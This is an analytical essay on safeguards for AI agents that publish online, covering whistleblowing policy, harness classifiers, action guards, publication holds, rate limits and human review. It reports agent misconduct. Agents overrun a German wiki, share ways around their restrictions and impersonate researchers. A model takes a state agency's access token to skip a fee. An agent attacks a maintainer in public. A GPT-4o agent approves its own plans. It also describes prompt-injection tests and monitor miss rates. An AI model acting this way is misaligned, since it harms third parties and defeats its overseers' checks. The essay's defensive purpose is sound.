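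In a broader study that November, *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) staged many kinds of misconduct and found that the reporting rate varied widely between model families. Agents reported substantially more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when the assigned task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow, which gave them other things to do.

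A reporting rate describes a model in a particular set-up. OpenClaw's default instructions tell the agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking, which is closer to "act boldly" than to a detailed procedure. If an operator adds "follow your conscience" to instructions like these, the agent may write to the police.

The case for letting agents report is that they may see things nobody else does. An agent that reconciles a hospital's records every night could be the first to find that someone is hiding deaths. A human employee who found this would be right to tell a regulator, and in some jobs would be obliged to. If the agent tells only its operator and the operator is responsible, the warning goes to someone with a reason to hide it. If the agent is wrong, telling a regulator also does less lasting harm than publishing, because the regulator can investigate before anyone is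 publicly named.

The first argument against letting an agent report crimes is that it often lacks context. The hospital's records might be a training exercise, or a copy with the explanations removed. An employee could ask a colleague about them, but the agent often has only the files. Someone who knows that an agent reports crimes could also plant false documents to get a rival investigated.

Models can also be poor judges of what deserves a report. In Anthropic's tests with Petri, an automated auditing tool it released in October 2025, models sometimes tried to report companies for conduct that the scenario described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models were following familiar story patterns more than weighing the harm.

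Even an accurate agent would produce many false reports, because it handles so many documents. Suppose agents carry out a million jobs, of which 100 involve a serious crime. If they report 90% of the crimes and wrongly report 0.1% of the innocent jobs, the authorities receive 90 true reports and about 1,000 false ones. Even if the false-report rate were ten times lower, more than half of the reports would be false. Regulators have procedures for human informants, whom they can interview, but a report from an agent may contain no more detail than the tip in Philadelphia.

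In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option". Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once Claude has exhausted other options, but it thinks Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for AI whistleblowing. Claude can still object or refuse to continue.

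This seems the right policy for accounts that publish. MJ Rathbun also presented its post as exposing wrongdoing, and it could cite a true fact, but it didn't have the maintainers' side of the story. The argument for reporting is strongest when the operator is the wrongdoer and people are in danger. For that case, a developer or platform could give agents a private channel to people who are independent of the operator and can check the evidence before passing it on.

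### When the judgement itself is wrong

Giving an agent better information doesn't always make it more restrained. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of the incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway. It would probably have passed a self-review that checked only whether it had considered the risk.

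That result has limits, because somebody had told the model to attack something, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In some incidents, the models also tried to stop the task, so their restraint did not fail completely. But Anthropic sees a related habit in most of the milder cases from October, including ones with no cyberattack exercise. It calls this habit "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted by Fortune. During a researcher's statistics project, for example, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. An agent with this habit could treat an instruction not to publish as another obstacle to finishing its task.

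According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has acknowledged that training alone is not sufficient, at least in the short term. Wording the instructions more carefully has the same weakness as more training, because the model still has to decide what the words cover. MJ Rathbun's instructions prohibited being an asshole, but the agent had to decide whether its post about Shambaugh broke that rule.

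## Automated checks between the agent and the public

Software outside the model, such as the harness, can block a command to publish no matter how the model interprets its instructions. It is also fast enough to inspect everything an agent does, including thousands of steps that no person would look at.

An automated check has to determine whether an action publishes anything and whether the text is risky. If it fails to detect that an action publishes something, it never evaluates the text.

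### Which actions publish

The simplest approach sorts actions by type. The operator lists the commands and tools that publish, such as `git push`, and the harness stops whenever the model requests one of them. Ordinary code can compare a request with the list without any judgement, so the same request always gets the same result, and no argument from the model can change it.

But the same push can make a private backup or publish an attack, and some tools can do almost anything. An agent allowed to run any Python program can publish from inside one without using a listed command. Users often grant this kind of permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules for commands it could run without asking. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language.

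Sorting by destination means that the operator lists which destinations are private, and the harness stops or inspects anything sent elsewhere. A firewall can enforce this list for any program the agent uses, because every program on the machine shares the same network connection.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which software approves the agent's actions in place of a person, checks whether a push is going somewhere public, private or trusted. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode refused the public upload, whereas a rule based on the type of action would have treated both uploads alike.

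Destinations can be hard to classify. GitHub hosts public and private projects at the same address, so a firewall alone can't separate them. The owner of a private project can also make it public later. An agent that searches the web can't work from a short list of allowed sites.

Sorting by predicted effect means having a model estimate what would happen if the action ran. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that does this. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does, and it treats chained commands as one action. This approach can handle tools or websites that nobody thought to list.

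An authorisation check by a guard model is harder to enforce because the answer is an estimate that depends on the model. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether guard models could tell if an operation was authorised, using 50 scenarios with four authorisation contexts each. On one set of 24 pairs, Qwen3.5-9B judged both members correctly in only 4, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 23. Another guard model, PolicyGuard, gave an invalid answer to 67 of 160 test inputs. A harness therefore needs a rule for invalid answers, and for publishing the safe rule is to treat them as refusals.

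### The Magentic-UI action guard

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a research prototype in which a person and several AI agents carry out web tasks together, checks actions using both a list and a model. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Magentic-UI* (2025) that every action passes through an "action guard" before it runs. The developer gives each type of action one of three labels in advance.

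| Label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must approve or reject it |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | It runs immediately |

Publishing on the web often falls into the middle group, because a click can either open a menu or send a message. For these actions, the guard gives a language model the proposed action and the history of the task. The model considers whether the action could affect someone's safety or security, be hard to undo, damage data or privacy, or affect other people. If the answer to any of these is yes, the user must approve the action.

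In the examples that the model's instructions also include, clicking a button that submits a form or sends an email needs approval, so the guard would probably have held the false police tip. Typing an ordinary search query doesn't need approval. The model answers only YES or NO, and it should require approval if it is unsure.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the whole system on 24 scenarios designed to trick or misuse it, such as a fake browser update and a web page with instructions to reveal the user's private keys. None of the attacks worked, but the action guard may have contributed little to this result. In 15 scenarios, the agent drew up a new plan and waited for the user to approve it, which is a separate safeguard. In four, it ignored or avoided the trap. It asked permission for the risky step in only three, and those attacks would have failed even if the user had approved, because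 the targeted files weren't on the agent's isolated machine.

In one scenario, the agent received instructions to open Magentic-UI's own web page and approve its own plans. A block on that address stopped it. When the researchers turned the protections off, they got an agent running on GPT-4o to approve its own actions this way. An AI account's approval page should therefore be somewhere the agent can't log in.

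Mozannar and colleagues didn't measure the guard's error rate separately, and none of their scenarios involved a false or damaging post. Their study of 12 users gives some idea of the guard's unnecessary stops. Half of the users thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though several wanted to approve payments. Some asked for a third option besides yes and no. An unnecessary question took these users a few seconds to answer, but it delays a post until morning if the account's operator is asleep.

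### A message board on a German wiki

The guard never checks actions labeled "never irreversible", so a wrong label can let an agent publish without being checked. In spring 2026, OpenAI had agents look things up on the web, which should have involved only reading, but they turned DseWiki, a German programming wiki, into a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

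Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found the posts and published a report in September. In passages quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the researchers say that the agents asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. OpenAI then confirmed in a statement that its agents "wrote to several internet sites" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

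Published counts range from 15,000 to 18,000 posts and are compatible. Reuters reported "more than 15,000" edits on DseWiki (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*), while SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 for the same site. The researchers' total of 18,000 apparently includes posts elsewhere. The best estimate is about 17,000 on DseWiki and 18,000 in all.

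OpenAI treated the agents' web access as read-only, but the agents could still use it to write to websites. A check that sorted actions by type would not have stopped them, because they had no publishing tool and opening a web page looks harmless. A list of permitted sites could have kept them off DseWiki, but it would also have made an open-ended search nearly impossible. Auto mode sends web requests to its classifier, which might flag an unusual one. For an agent that only needs to read, the most reliable solution is probably a stored copy of the web, because nothing written to the copy would reach anyone.

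Clark suggests giving agents their own channel that people can monitor. In a Google DeepMind experiment that Clark describes, 100 agents had a message board, private messages and a shared library. The agents used these partly to spread a way of cheating, but the researchers could trace how it spread. Such a channel might remove one reason for agents to write on other people's sites, but it wouldn't prevent them from doing so.

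Accounts differ on how well OpenAI's monitoring worked. Stanciuc wrote that it flagged nothing. The Nightingale researchers say that OpenAI found out, and that the agents' activity fell sharply a day later. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, adds that unnamed employees had known for weeks before Reuters broke the story. The researchers' account seems more likely, but even if it is right, OpenAI stepped in only after thousands of posts. The wiki's moderators had to delete pages themselves in June, and one agent responded by telling the others where to find a backup page.

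The Nightingale researchers later added ten more websites to their report. Volunteers have traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though much of this is unconfirmed.

### Checking the text

Once the harness detects that an action will publish something, it can inspect the text. Several narrow checks work better than asking a model whether a post is "risky", because the harness can give each check the evidence it needs and the model doesn't have to guess which harm the operator has in mind.

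A check for named people needs the post's text, software that recognises names, and a way to separate public figures from private individuals, such as looking for an encyclopedia entry. It would have found Scott Shambaugh's name in the title of MJ Rathbun's post. It would miss a description such as "the volunteer who closed my pull request", which identifies him to anyone who opens the thread. Harmless posts also contain names, since software blogs often credit people, so it is better for a name to trigger other checks than to block the post.

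A check for accusations looks for claims that someone behaved badly or had bad motives. A language model can usually find these from the text alone, including those in a post that called a man insecure and hypocritical. But the text doesn't show whether an accusation is true, so the check would flag a careful report of fraud along with an invented one. It would also miss harm that involves no accusation, such as an admiring profile that reveals where someone lives.

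Software can easily recognise access keys and card numbers because they have standard formats. The harness can also compare a draft with the operator's stored secrets, which would catch a password that looks like an ordinary word. Confidential facts are harder to detect because they have no standard format. Software can recognise a street address, but whether the address is private depends on whose it is and where the agent found it.

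Auto mode has separate rules for secrets and for confidential information, covering who may have access to each and where the agent may send it. Anthropic also lists sending a user's code or secrets to an outside service among the actions that the classifier should never approve. A check on text can't find a face in a photo, so it would not have caught the user images that OpenAI's agents uploaded. It can also miss details that identify someone only in combination. An agent might mention a woman's employer in one post, her street in another and the time she walks her dog in a third.

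The software needs the agent's sources as well as the draft to find unsupported facts. A model can then look for a passage that supports each claim. This won't catch errors in the sources or relevant facts that the draft leaves out. MJ Rathbun's post accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy based on a true claim about his own code, but it didn't deal fairly with his reason for turning the agent away.

Quotations are easier to check because they have to match the source exactly, so ordinary code can search for the words. This check would have caught the quotations that Ars Technica wrongly attributed to Shambaugh, but his blog blocks AI scrapers, so the software would have had to reject any quotation whose source it couldn't open. An exact match doesn't show whether the agent has quoted someone out of context.

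Giving a checker the agent's sources can expose it to instructions planted by an attacker, for example in a web page. For this reason, Anthropic withholds what the agent has read from auto mode's classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier's decisions. When both were included, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But without them, the classifier can't distinguish details the agent looked up from details it made up.

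Anthropic accepts this for code, where the danger is usually visible in the command itself. For a blog, one of the main things to check is whether the agent made something up. An operator could use two models. The first would read the sources and list the draft's unsupported claims. The second would see only that list and the draft, and would decide whether to block the post. Text planted in the sources could still mislead the first model, but it would not reach the second directly.

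A check for impersonation compares a post with the identity the account is supposed to have. It needs the names of the account and its operator, and a list of things an AI can't truthfully claim, such as having seen a suspect in the street. It should cover usernames as well as text. Some agents on DseWiki signed themselves "OpenAIResearcher", which readers could take for an employee. A list of real people's names would not have flagged that username, because it isn't anyone's name. Agents there also discussed ways to impersonate the site's moderators, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. Even a good check misses posts that readers assume a person wrote but that make no false claim about their author.

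All of these checks can pass every post and still miss harm that comes from quantity. One message containing a test answer does little damage to a wiki, but thousands of them bury its other content. To detect this, the software needs a record of what all of an operator's agents have posted and where.

Counting posts by account isn't enough. The agents on DseWiki used 3,700 names over six weeks, so each name made fewer than five posts on average, which is within any normal limit. Counting by destination gives about 400 posts a day, on a site that used to get two edits a year. If the posts had been spread evenly, a limit of 50 a day for each site would have stopped about 88% of them. But a counter includes only the actions the harness recognises as posts, and OpenAI's agents weren't supposed to be able to post at all.

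A volume limit also fails to catch a single harmful post, such as MJ Rathbun's, or activity spread thinly over many sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gives the example of a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited almost 30 times from May to July, or less than once every two days.

### How often a working check fails

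Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode are only a rough guide to how well a publishing check might work, because they cover coding actions, such as deleting files or sending data to a server, rather than the content of posts.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in its own project without further checks. Most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage rechecks the actions it flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed, for example by using a password it happened to find.

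| | False stops | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could easily be from about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% figure is much more precise, but it describes the work of one company's staff.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This problem would probably be worse for an autonomous AI account, because its operator gives general instructions and rarely mentions a particular post. An instruction to blog about open-source software could seem to authorise almost anything on the subject, including an attack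 on a maintainer. The destination of MJ Rathbun's post wouldn't have raised suspicion either, because it was the agent's own blog.

In newer figures that Anthropic published in August 2026, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, or 89%, while paid human testers blocked 13.6% of the same commands. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. These tests used different actions from the earlier test that gave 17%, so they don't show how much that figure has improved. Anthropic gave no new false-stop rate, and a classifier can catch more dangerous actions by stopping more actions overall.

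Strangers also try to trick public accounts into posting things. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode through planted instructions, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode, such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

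BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harsher test, with 128 scenarios involving tasks such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs. The requests varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and wrongly stopped 22 of the other 111 (20%). Another Claude model judged which actions were dangerous, with some human checking. This summary is second-hand and the scenarios were meant to be difficult, so 81% is a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

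Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, which missed about 64 dangerous ones. The other 51 misses never reached it because auto mode's rules had let them through, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

### When harmful posts are rare

Even a low false-stop rate produces many false stops when nearly all posts are harmless. Suppose a group of accounts tries to publish 100,000 posts, 100 of them harmful, and a check has auto mode's original error rates. The check would catch 83 of the harmful posts and miss 17. It would also wrongly stop 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless posts, or about 400, so only about one in six stopped posts would be harmful. If 1,000 of the 100,000 posts were harmful, about two-thirds of the stopped posts would be harmful.

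Used alone, the fast filter would catch 93 of the 100 harmful posts but also stop about 8,500 harmless ones. If stopped posts never appear, each extra harmful post caught would mean losing about 780 harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful post does at least 780 times as much lasting harm as a harmless one does good. In the earlier example, a harmless post was worth 10 units and an irreversible harmful one lost 1,000, a ratio of only 100, so the slower second stage would be worth having.

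The miss rate also depends on what happens after a stop. Auto mode gives the agent the reason for each refusal and lets it try something else, so a false stop usually leads to just one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode refers the decision to the user, or ends the session if there is no user to ask.

Telling an agent why a check blocked its action works well for coding, where there is often a safer way to finish the task. But an agent that learns why its post was blocked can reword it until it passes, without making it less harmful. If each version of a harmful post had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one in three getting through would be 43%. The real figure is probably lower when the versions are similar, because the check is likely to flag the same accusation again. A publishing harness should still count all versions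 of a post together and, after the first refusal for an accusation or private data, hold the post for the operator.

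## Delays before and during release

Delaying a post helps only if something useful happens before it goes out. Four methods slow publication, and each relies on something different happening during the delay.

| Device | How it works | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The harness waits a fixed time, then publishes unless someone cancels | Time for a person or program to look |
| Cooling-off period | The agent rereads its draft after a wait and decides again | Time for new information to reach the agent |
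| Rate limit | The harness publishes at most a set number of posts an hour | Less harm per hour |
| Staged audience | A few readers see the post before everyone else | Objections while the harm is still small |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways agents fail their users, suggests that designers ask how long users have before an action takes effect. MJ Rathbun's operator had almost no time, because the agent published its attack immediately after saving it.

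The agent must not be able to change the length of a delay. MJ Rathbun's operator told The Shamblog that he had instructed the agent to set up timed jobs for almost everything and to manage them itself, so it could have shortened any delay that ran as one of those jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with responses ranging from throttling and pausing to shutting the agent down.

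### How much a hold catches

Suppose that while someone is watching the queue, objections to a bad post arise at a rate of k per hour. A hold of T hours then catches this share of the posts that would draw an objection:

1 − exp(−kT)

If k is 0.5, the average objection takes two hours to arrive. A one-hour hold catches 39% of these posts and a four-hour hold catches 86%. If nobody is watching, k is zero and a hold of any length catches nothing.

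The formula leaves out harmful posts that the watcher would never object to. If these make up a quarter of all harmful posts, the four-hour hold catches 65% of the total. The formula also assumes that an objection is equally likely in every hour, which is optimistic for long holds because someone who has read a post twice without objecting probably won't object the third time.

Most operators watch for only part of the day. Suppose an operator watches from 9 to 5 and the agent writes at all hours. A four-hour hold then catches only 33% of the posts that would draw an objection, because half of all holds start and finish while he is away. The harness can fix this by counting only the hours when someone is on duty. A post written at 3 p.m. would then go out at 11 the next morning.

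A long queue also lowers k. If one person divides their attention equally among ten waiting posts, k for each might fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and a four-hour hold would catch only 18%. An account that relies on holds therefore needs a limit on how many posts can wait at once.

There is little evidence on realistic values of k. *Thread With Caution* (2022) asked users of a Reddit debating forum how quickly moderators usually act on uncivil comments. Four said almost immediately, 25 said within a few hours, 13 said within the day, and 12 said the comment stays up. A k of 0.5 is plausible for a forum like this, but thousands of people can see and report a published comment, while a held post may have only one potential reader, who may be asleep.

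### What the delay costs

A hold also delays harmless posts, which may lose value while they wait. The table compares a routine essay with an urgent security warning. Each has a 5% chance of being harmful, and k is 0.5 throughout. The essay is worth 10 units and loses 0.05 units an hour, and a harmful essay would cause 100 units of lasting harm. The warning is worth 500 units and loses 40% of its remaining value each hour, and a false warning would cause 1,000 units of lasting harm.

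| Hold | Bad posts caught | Essay: harm prevented | Essay: value lost | Warning: harm prevented | Warning: value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 39% | 2.0 | 0.05 | 20 | 190 |
| 4 hours | 86% | 4.3 | 0.2 | 43 | 413 |
| 8 hours | 98% | 4.9 | 0.4 | 49 | 467 |
| 24 hours | Nearly 100% | 5.0 | 1.1 | 50 | 475 |

The essay gains from every hold in the table, while the warning loses far more than it gains even in the first hour. For a post that loses value at a steady rate of v per hour, the best hold ends when another moment of waiting would cost as much as it saves. With p as the chance of harm and L as the lasting loss, this happens at

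T = (1/k) × ln(pLk / ((1 − p)v))

For the essay, T is about eight hours. If the watcher were slow and k were only 0.05, the best hold would be about 33 hours and would catch 81% of the bad posts. If k were below about 0.01, as it would be with nobody watching, the operator would do better to publish immediately, because the essay would lose value faster than anyone would find problems with it.

### Rate limits and small audiences

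A rate limit works even when nobody is watching, because it restricts how much an agent can publish before someone notices a problem. If an agent writes 30 posts an hour, 1% of them harmful, and its operator checks every ten hours, it will publish about three harmful posts between checks. A limit of three posts an hour reduces the average to 0.3, but it also stops nine out of ten harmless posts. That tradeoff is worthwhile when the agent has started repeating a mistake, but not when its posts are useful.

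People may also write differently under a rate limit. *Key to Kindness* (2024) mentions an experiment that tried to reduce polarisation by using "slow mode" on the chat service Discord to limit people to one message every two minutes. A person may use the wait to think. An agent can write many drafts in that time, so the operator should expect the limit to reduce the number of posts but not to improve them.

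Showing a post to a small audience first can provide the watchers that a hold lacks. Suppose a false post would eventually reach 1,000 people, and the harness first shows it to 50 of them for four hours. If each of the 50 objects at a rate of 0.01 per hour, their combined k is 0.5 per hour, and 86% of such posts go no further. On average, about 180 people see each false post instead of 1,000. The harness has to pause the release automatically when an objection arrives, because the operator may be away.

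If a post goes to a small audience first, those readers need to be people who might notice a problem with it. Subscribers to MJ Rathbun's blog would have had little reason to doubt its account of Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh knew which claims were false and would have objected quickly if he had been shown the draft first. Newspapers often ask the people they criticise for comment before publishing. Starting with a small audience is little help with a leaked password, because the first reader can copy it.

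A smaller audience also does not make the author more careful. The neighbourhood network Nextdoor ran two randomised trials, with 200,000 users in total, to test whether hiding offensive content would lead people to write less of it or participate more. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports that it did neither. Showing an AI account's bad posts to fewer people similarly benefits readers but gives the agent no reason to write fewer of them.

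### Experiments on people who pause

The largest experiment on prompting people before they post took place on Twitter over six weeks in early 2021. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) randomly assigned 219,052 users to two groups. When software detected that a user was about to send an offensive reply, one group could post as usual, while the other saw a prompt that showed them the reply and let them send, edit or delete it.

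People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Of 100 sampled revisions, 37 were less offensive than the original, three were worse, and 60 were equally offensive, often because the only change was replacing some letters with asterisks. The prompt therefore stopped or softened about 17% of the replies it appeared on. The prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies per user, an average of 5.8 instead of 6.2.

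The prompt's effect is small but well established, and it weakened with repetition as people became more likely to send their replies unchanged. Users in the two groups later deleted about the same number of tweets, so the prompt doesn't seem to have prevented many posts that people would regret. The experiment tested a prompt more than a delay, because users could press "Tweet" again immediately.

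Researchers have tested real delays in bargaining experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so someone who rejects a low offer gives up money to punish the other player. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that people accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered immediately, but around 65–75% after a delay of about ten minutes.

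A longer wait doesn't always help. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* describes a large internet experiment with a 24-hour cooling-off period. Players rejected fewer offers after the wait when they were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they were dividing cash.

Delays probably help because anger fades. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) gave people an easy or a hard quiz and then asked them to join an online discussion. Among people who took the hard quiz and saw hostile comments, 68% of posts were abusive or disruptive, compared with 35% among those who took the easy quiz and saw civil comments. On CNN.com, users who had just had a comment flagged were less likely to have their next one flagged if they waited longer before posting again. This could partly be because calmer people wait longer.

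*Queueing for Civility* (Verma, Islam and colleagues, 2025) proposes holding comments that would make a discussion too angry and reassessing them whenever a new comment arrives. It estimates from 15,000 past Reddit interactions that this could reduce the spread of anger and hate speech by up to 15%, while holding 4% of comments for an average of 47 seconds. Nobody in those discussions experienced the delay, so the estimate can't show whether it would have made anyone reconsider.

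### What a model gains from waiting

A cooling-off period for an agent has to change the text the model receives. Unlike a person, whose mood can change during an hour's wait, a language model does nothing between calls. If the harness sends it the same text an hour later, any difference in its answer will be due to chance.

One change is to review the draft in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored each review on a scale combining the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, and a review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from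 the fresh one. A fresh session is therefore better for a second review, though even then the model found only about 27% of the errors. The fresh reviews were also in English and the others in Korean, which may have affected the scores.

Reviewing a draft in a new session may matter more when the draft is risky. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes and emails, either in the conversation where the model had taken the action or in a new one. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct in the original conversation. In one setting, they were five times as likely there to approve code written under the influence of planted malicious instructions. Letting a model reason at greater length didn't reliably help. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference,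 so the agent's name can stay on a draft under review.

Adding a single word can help a model correct many more errors in its answers, without any delay. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted errors into the answers of 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The models often failed to correct these errors but corrected identical ones in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of this gap. But when Tsui showed models their own real mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. A model may therefore miss most of its own mistakes even when it looks at them afresh.

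Prompts to reflect can also backfire. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for a bigger reward. Agents that had to question themselves gave in sooner. The task was artificial, but the result is a reason to test a reflection prompt before relying on it.

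Neither Song nor Khullar and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the length of the wait. The strongest reason to expect a delay to help a model is that circumstances may change during the wait. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that plans to wish someone luck before an interview, which is then cancelled. In Yang's design, the assistant must check every scheduled message against the latest context before sending it. It can also schedule a decision without writing the message in advance, so the model has no earlier draft to favor.

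### Disputes that escalate within hours

MJ Rathbun's attack came about half an hour after the rejection. A four-hour hold would have given the operator time to read the post before it went out, but he probably wouldn't have read it. He told The Shamblog that when the agent reported a comment or mention, he usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". For this operator k was close to zero, and the hold would probably only have delayed the post by four hours. A cooling-off period might not have changed the agent's decision either, because nobody else would have seen the draft and been able to object.

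Delays could calm a dispute by giving the other side time to cool down. If each of an agent's replies has to wait four hours, it can complete at most six exchanges a day. But the same delay would apply to an apology, which still needs a check because it might repeat the accusation. An agent should be able to delete its own posts without waiting, since delaying a deletion only gives a harmful post more readers.

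An agent that keeps the same aim can wait for a hold to end. Even a fresh session of MJ Rathbun would have started by loading the instruction "Don't stand down" from its personality file, so the session that rereads a draft should leave out the agent's personality file.

For posts with a serious risk of lasting harm, the harness can treat silence as a refusal when the hold ends. *Right to History* (2026), a design for software that controls and records an agent's actions, uses this rule. If a person approves the action, the software checks the agent's permissions again before running it, because they may have changed during the wait. An operator could apply the rule to criticism of private individuals but let film reviews go out when their hold ends, so that the reviews still appear if the operator is away for a week.

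## Human review before publication

A hold gives someone the chance to object to a post, while human review requires a person to read and approve the finished text before it goes out. The reviewer may have information that the agent and its software lack. But the approval record doesn't show whether the reviewer checked every claim or clicked "approve" without reading.

### What the reviewer needs to see

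An approval request that reads only "Publish new blog post?" gives the reviewer no basis for a decision. The table lists what a useful request would contain, with MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh as the example.

| What to show | In this case | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text | About 1,100 words, with the title and links | Insults and guesses about motives |
| Account and destination | MJ Rathbun's public blog | Who will be able to read it |
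| People named | Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer | The target is a private individual |
| A source for each claim | GitHub for his merged code, nothing for his feeling threatened | Which claims the agent invented |
| What prompted it | He had just closed the agent's pull request | The post may be retaliation |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such information helps. The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name looked fine. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions.

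| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising that information better is less certain, because the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

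The best interface quoted the user's original instruction and showed the exact action as the monitoring software had recorded it. It also summed up the combined effect of the agent's steps in one sentence, linked that sentence to the evidence, and flagged any missing evidence. For MJ Rathbun's post, the sentence might have read, "This post tells the public that Scott Shambaugh rejected code because he felt threatened," followed by "Source: none found."

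Software should write the summary that the reviewer sees, because an agent can leave out the part that matters. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) had 15 language models decide whether to approve agents' requests. In one test, the agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss, but its command would also have sent a hidden copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card that software had built from the command. Over 23 such attacks, the models caught 30% from the descriptions and 98% from the cards.

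The cards also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. No people took part, so the test doesn't measure how often a human would catch the hidden copy, but it shows that nobody can catch what the request leaves out. MJ Rathbun would probably have described its attack as a post about gatekeeping in open source, which roughly matches its title.

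### Approving a topic, a draft or publication

Human review here means that an operator has approved publishing a specific text now, to a specific destination and from a specific account. Approving a topic doesn't count, because it allows the agent to write about the topic before the operator has seen any text. Approving a draft doesn't count either, because the operator may have accepted the text for a later date or another audience.

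MJ Rathbun's operator wanted the agent to blog about its open-source work, so he had approved a topic at most. Approving a topic isn't enough, and neither is approving a draft, because the facts may change before publication. A post about a company's outage may be accurate on Monday but false by Friday if the company has fixed the problem.

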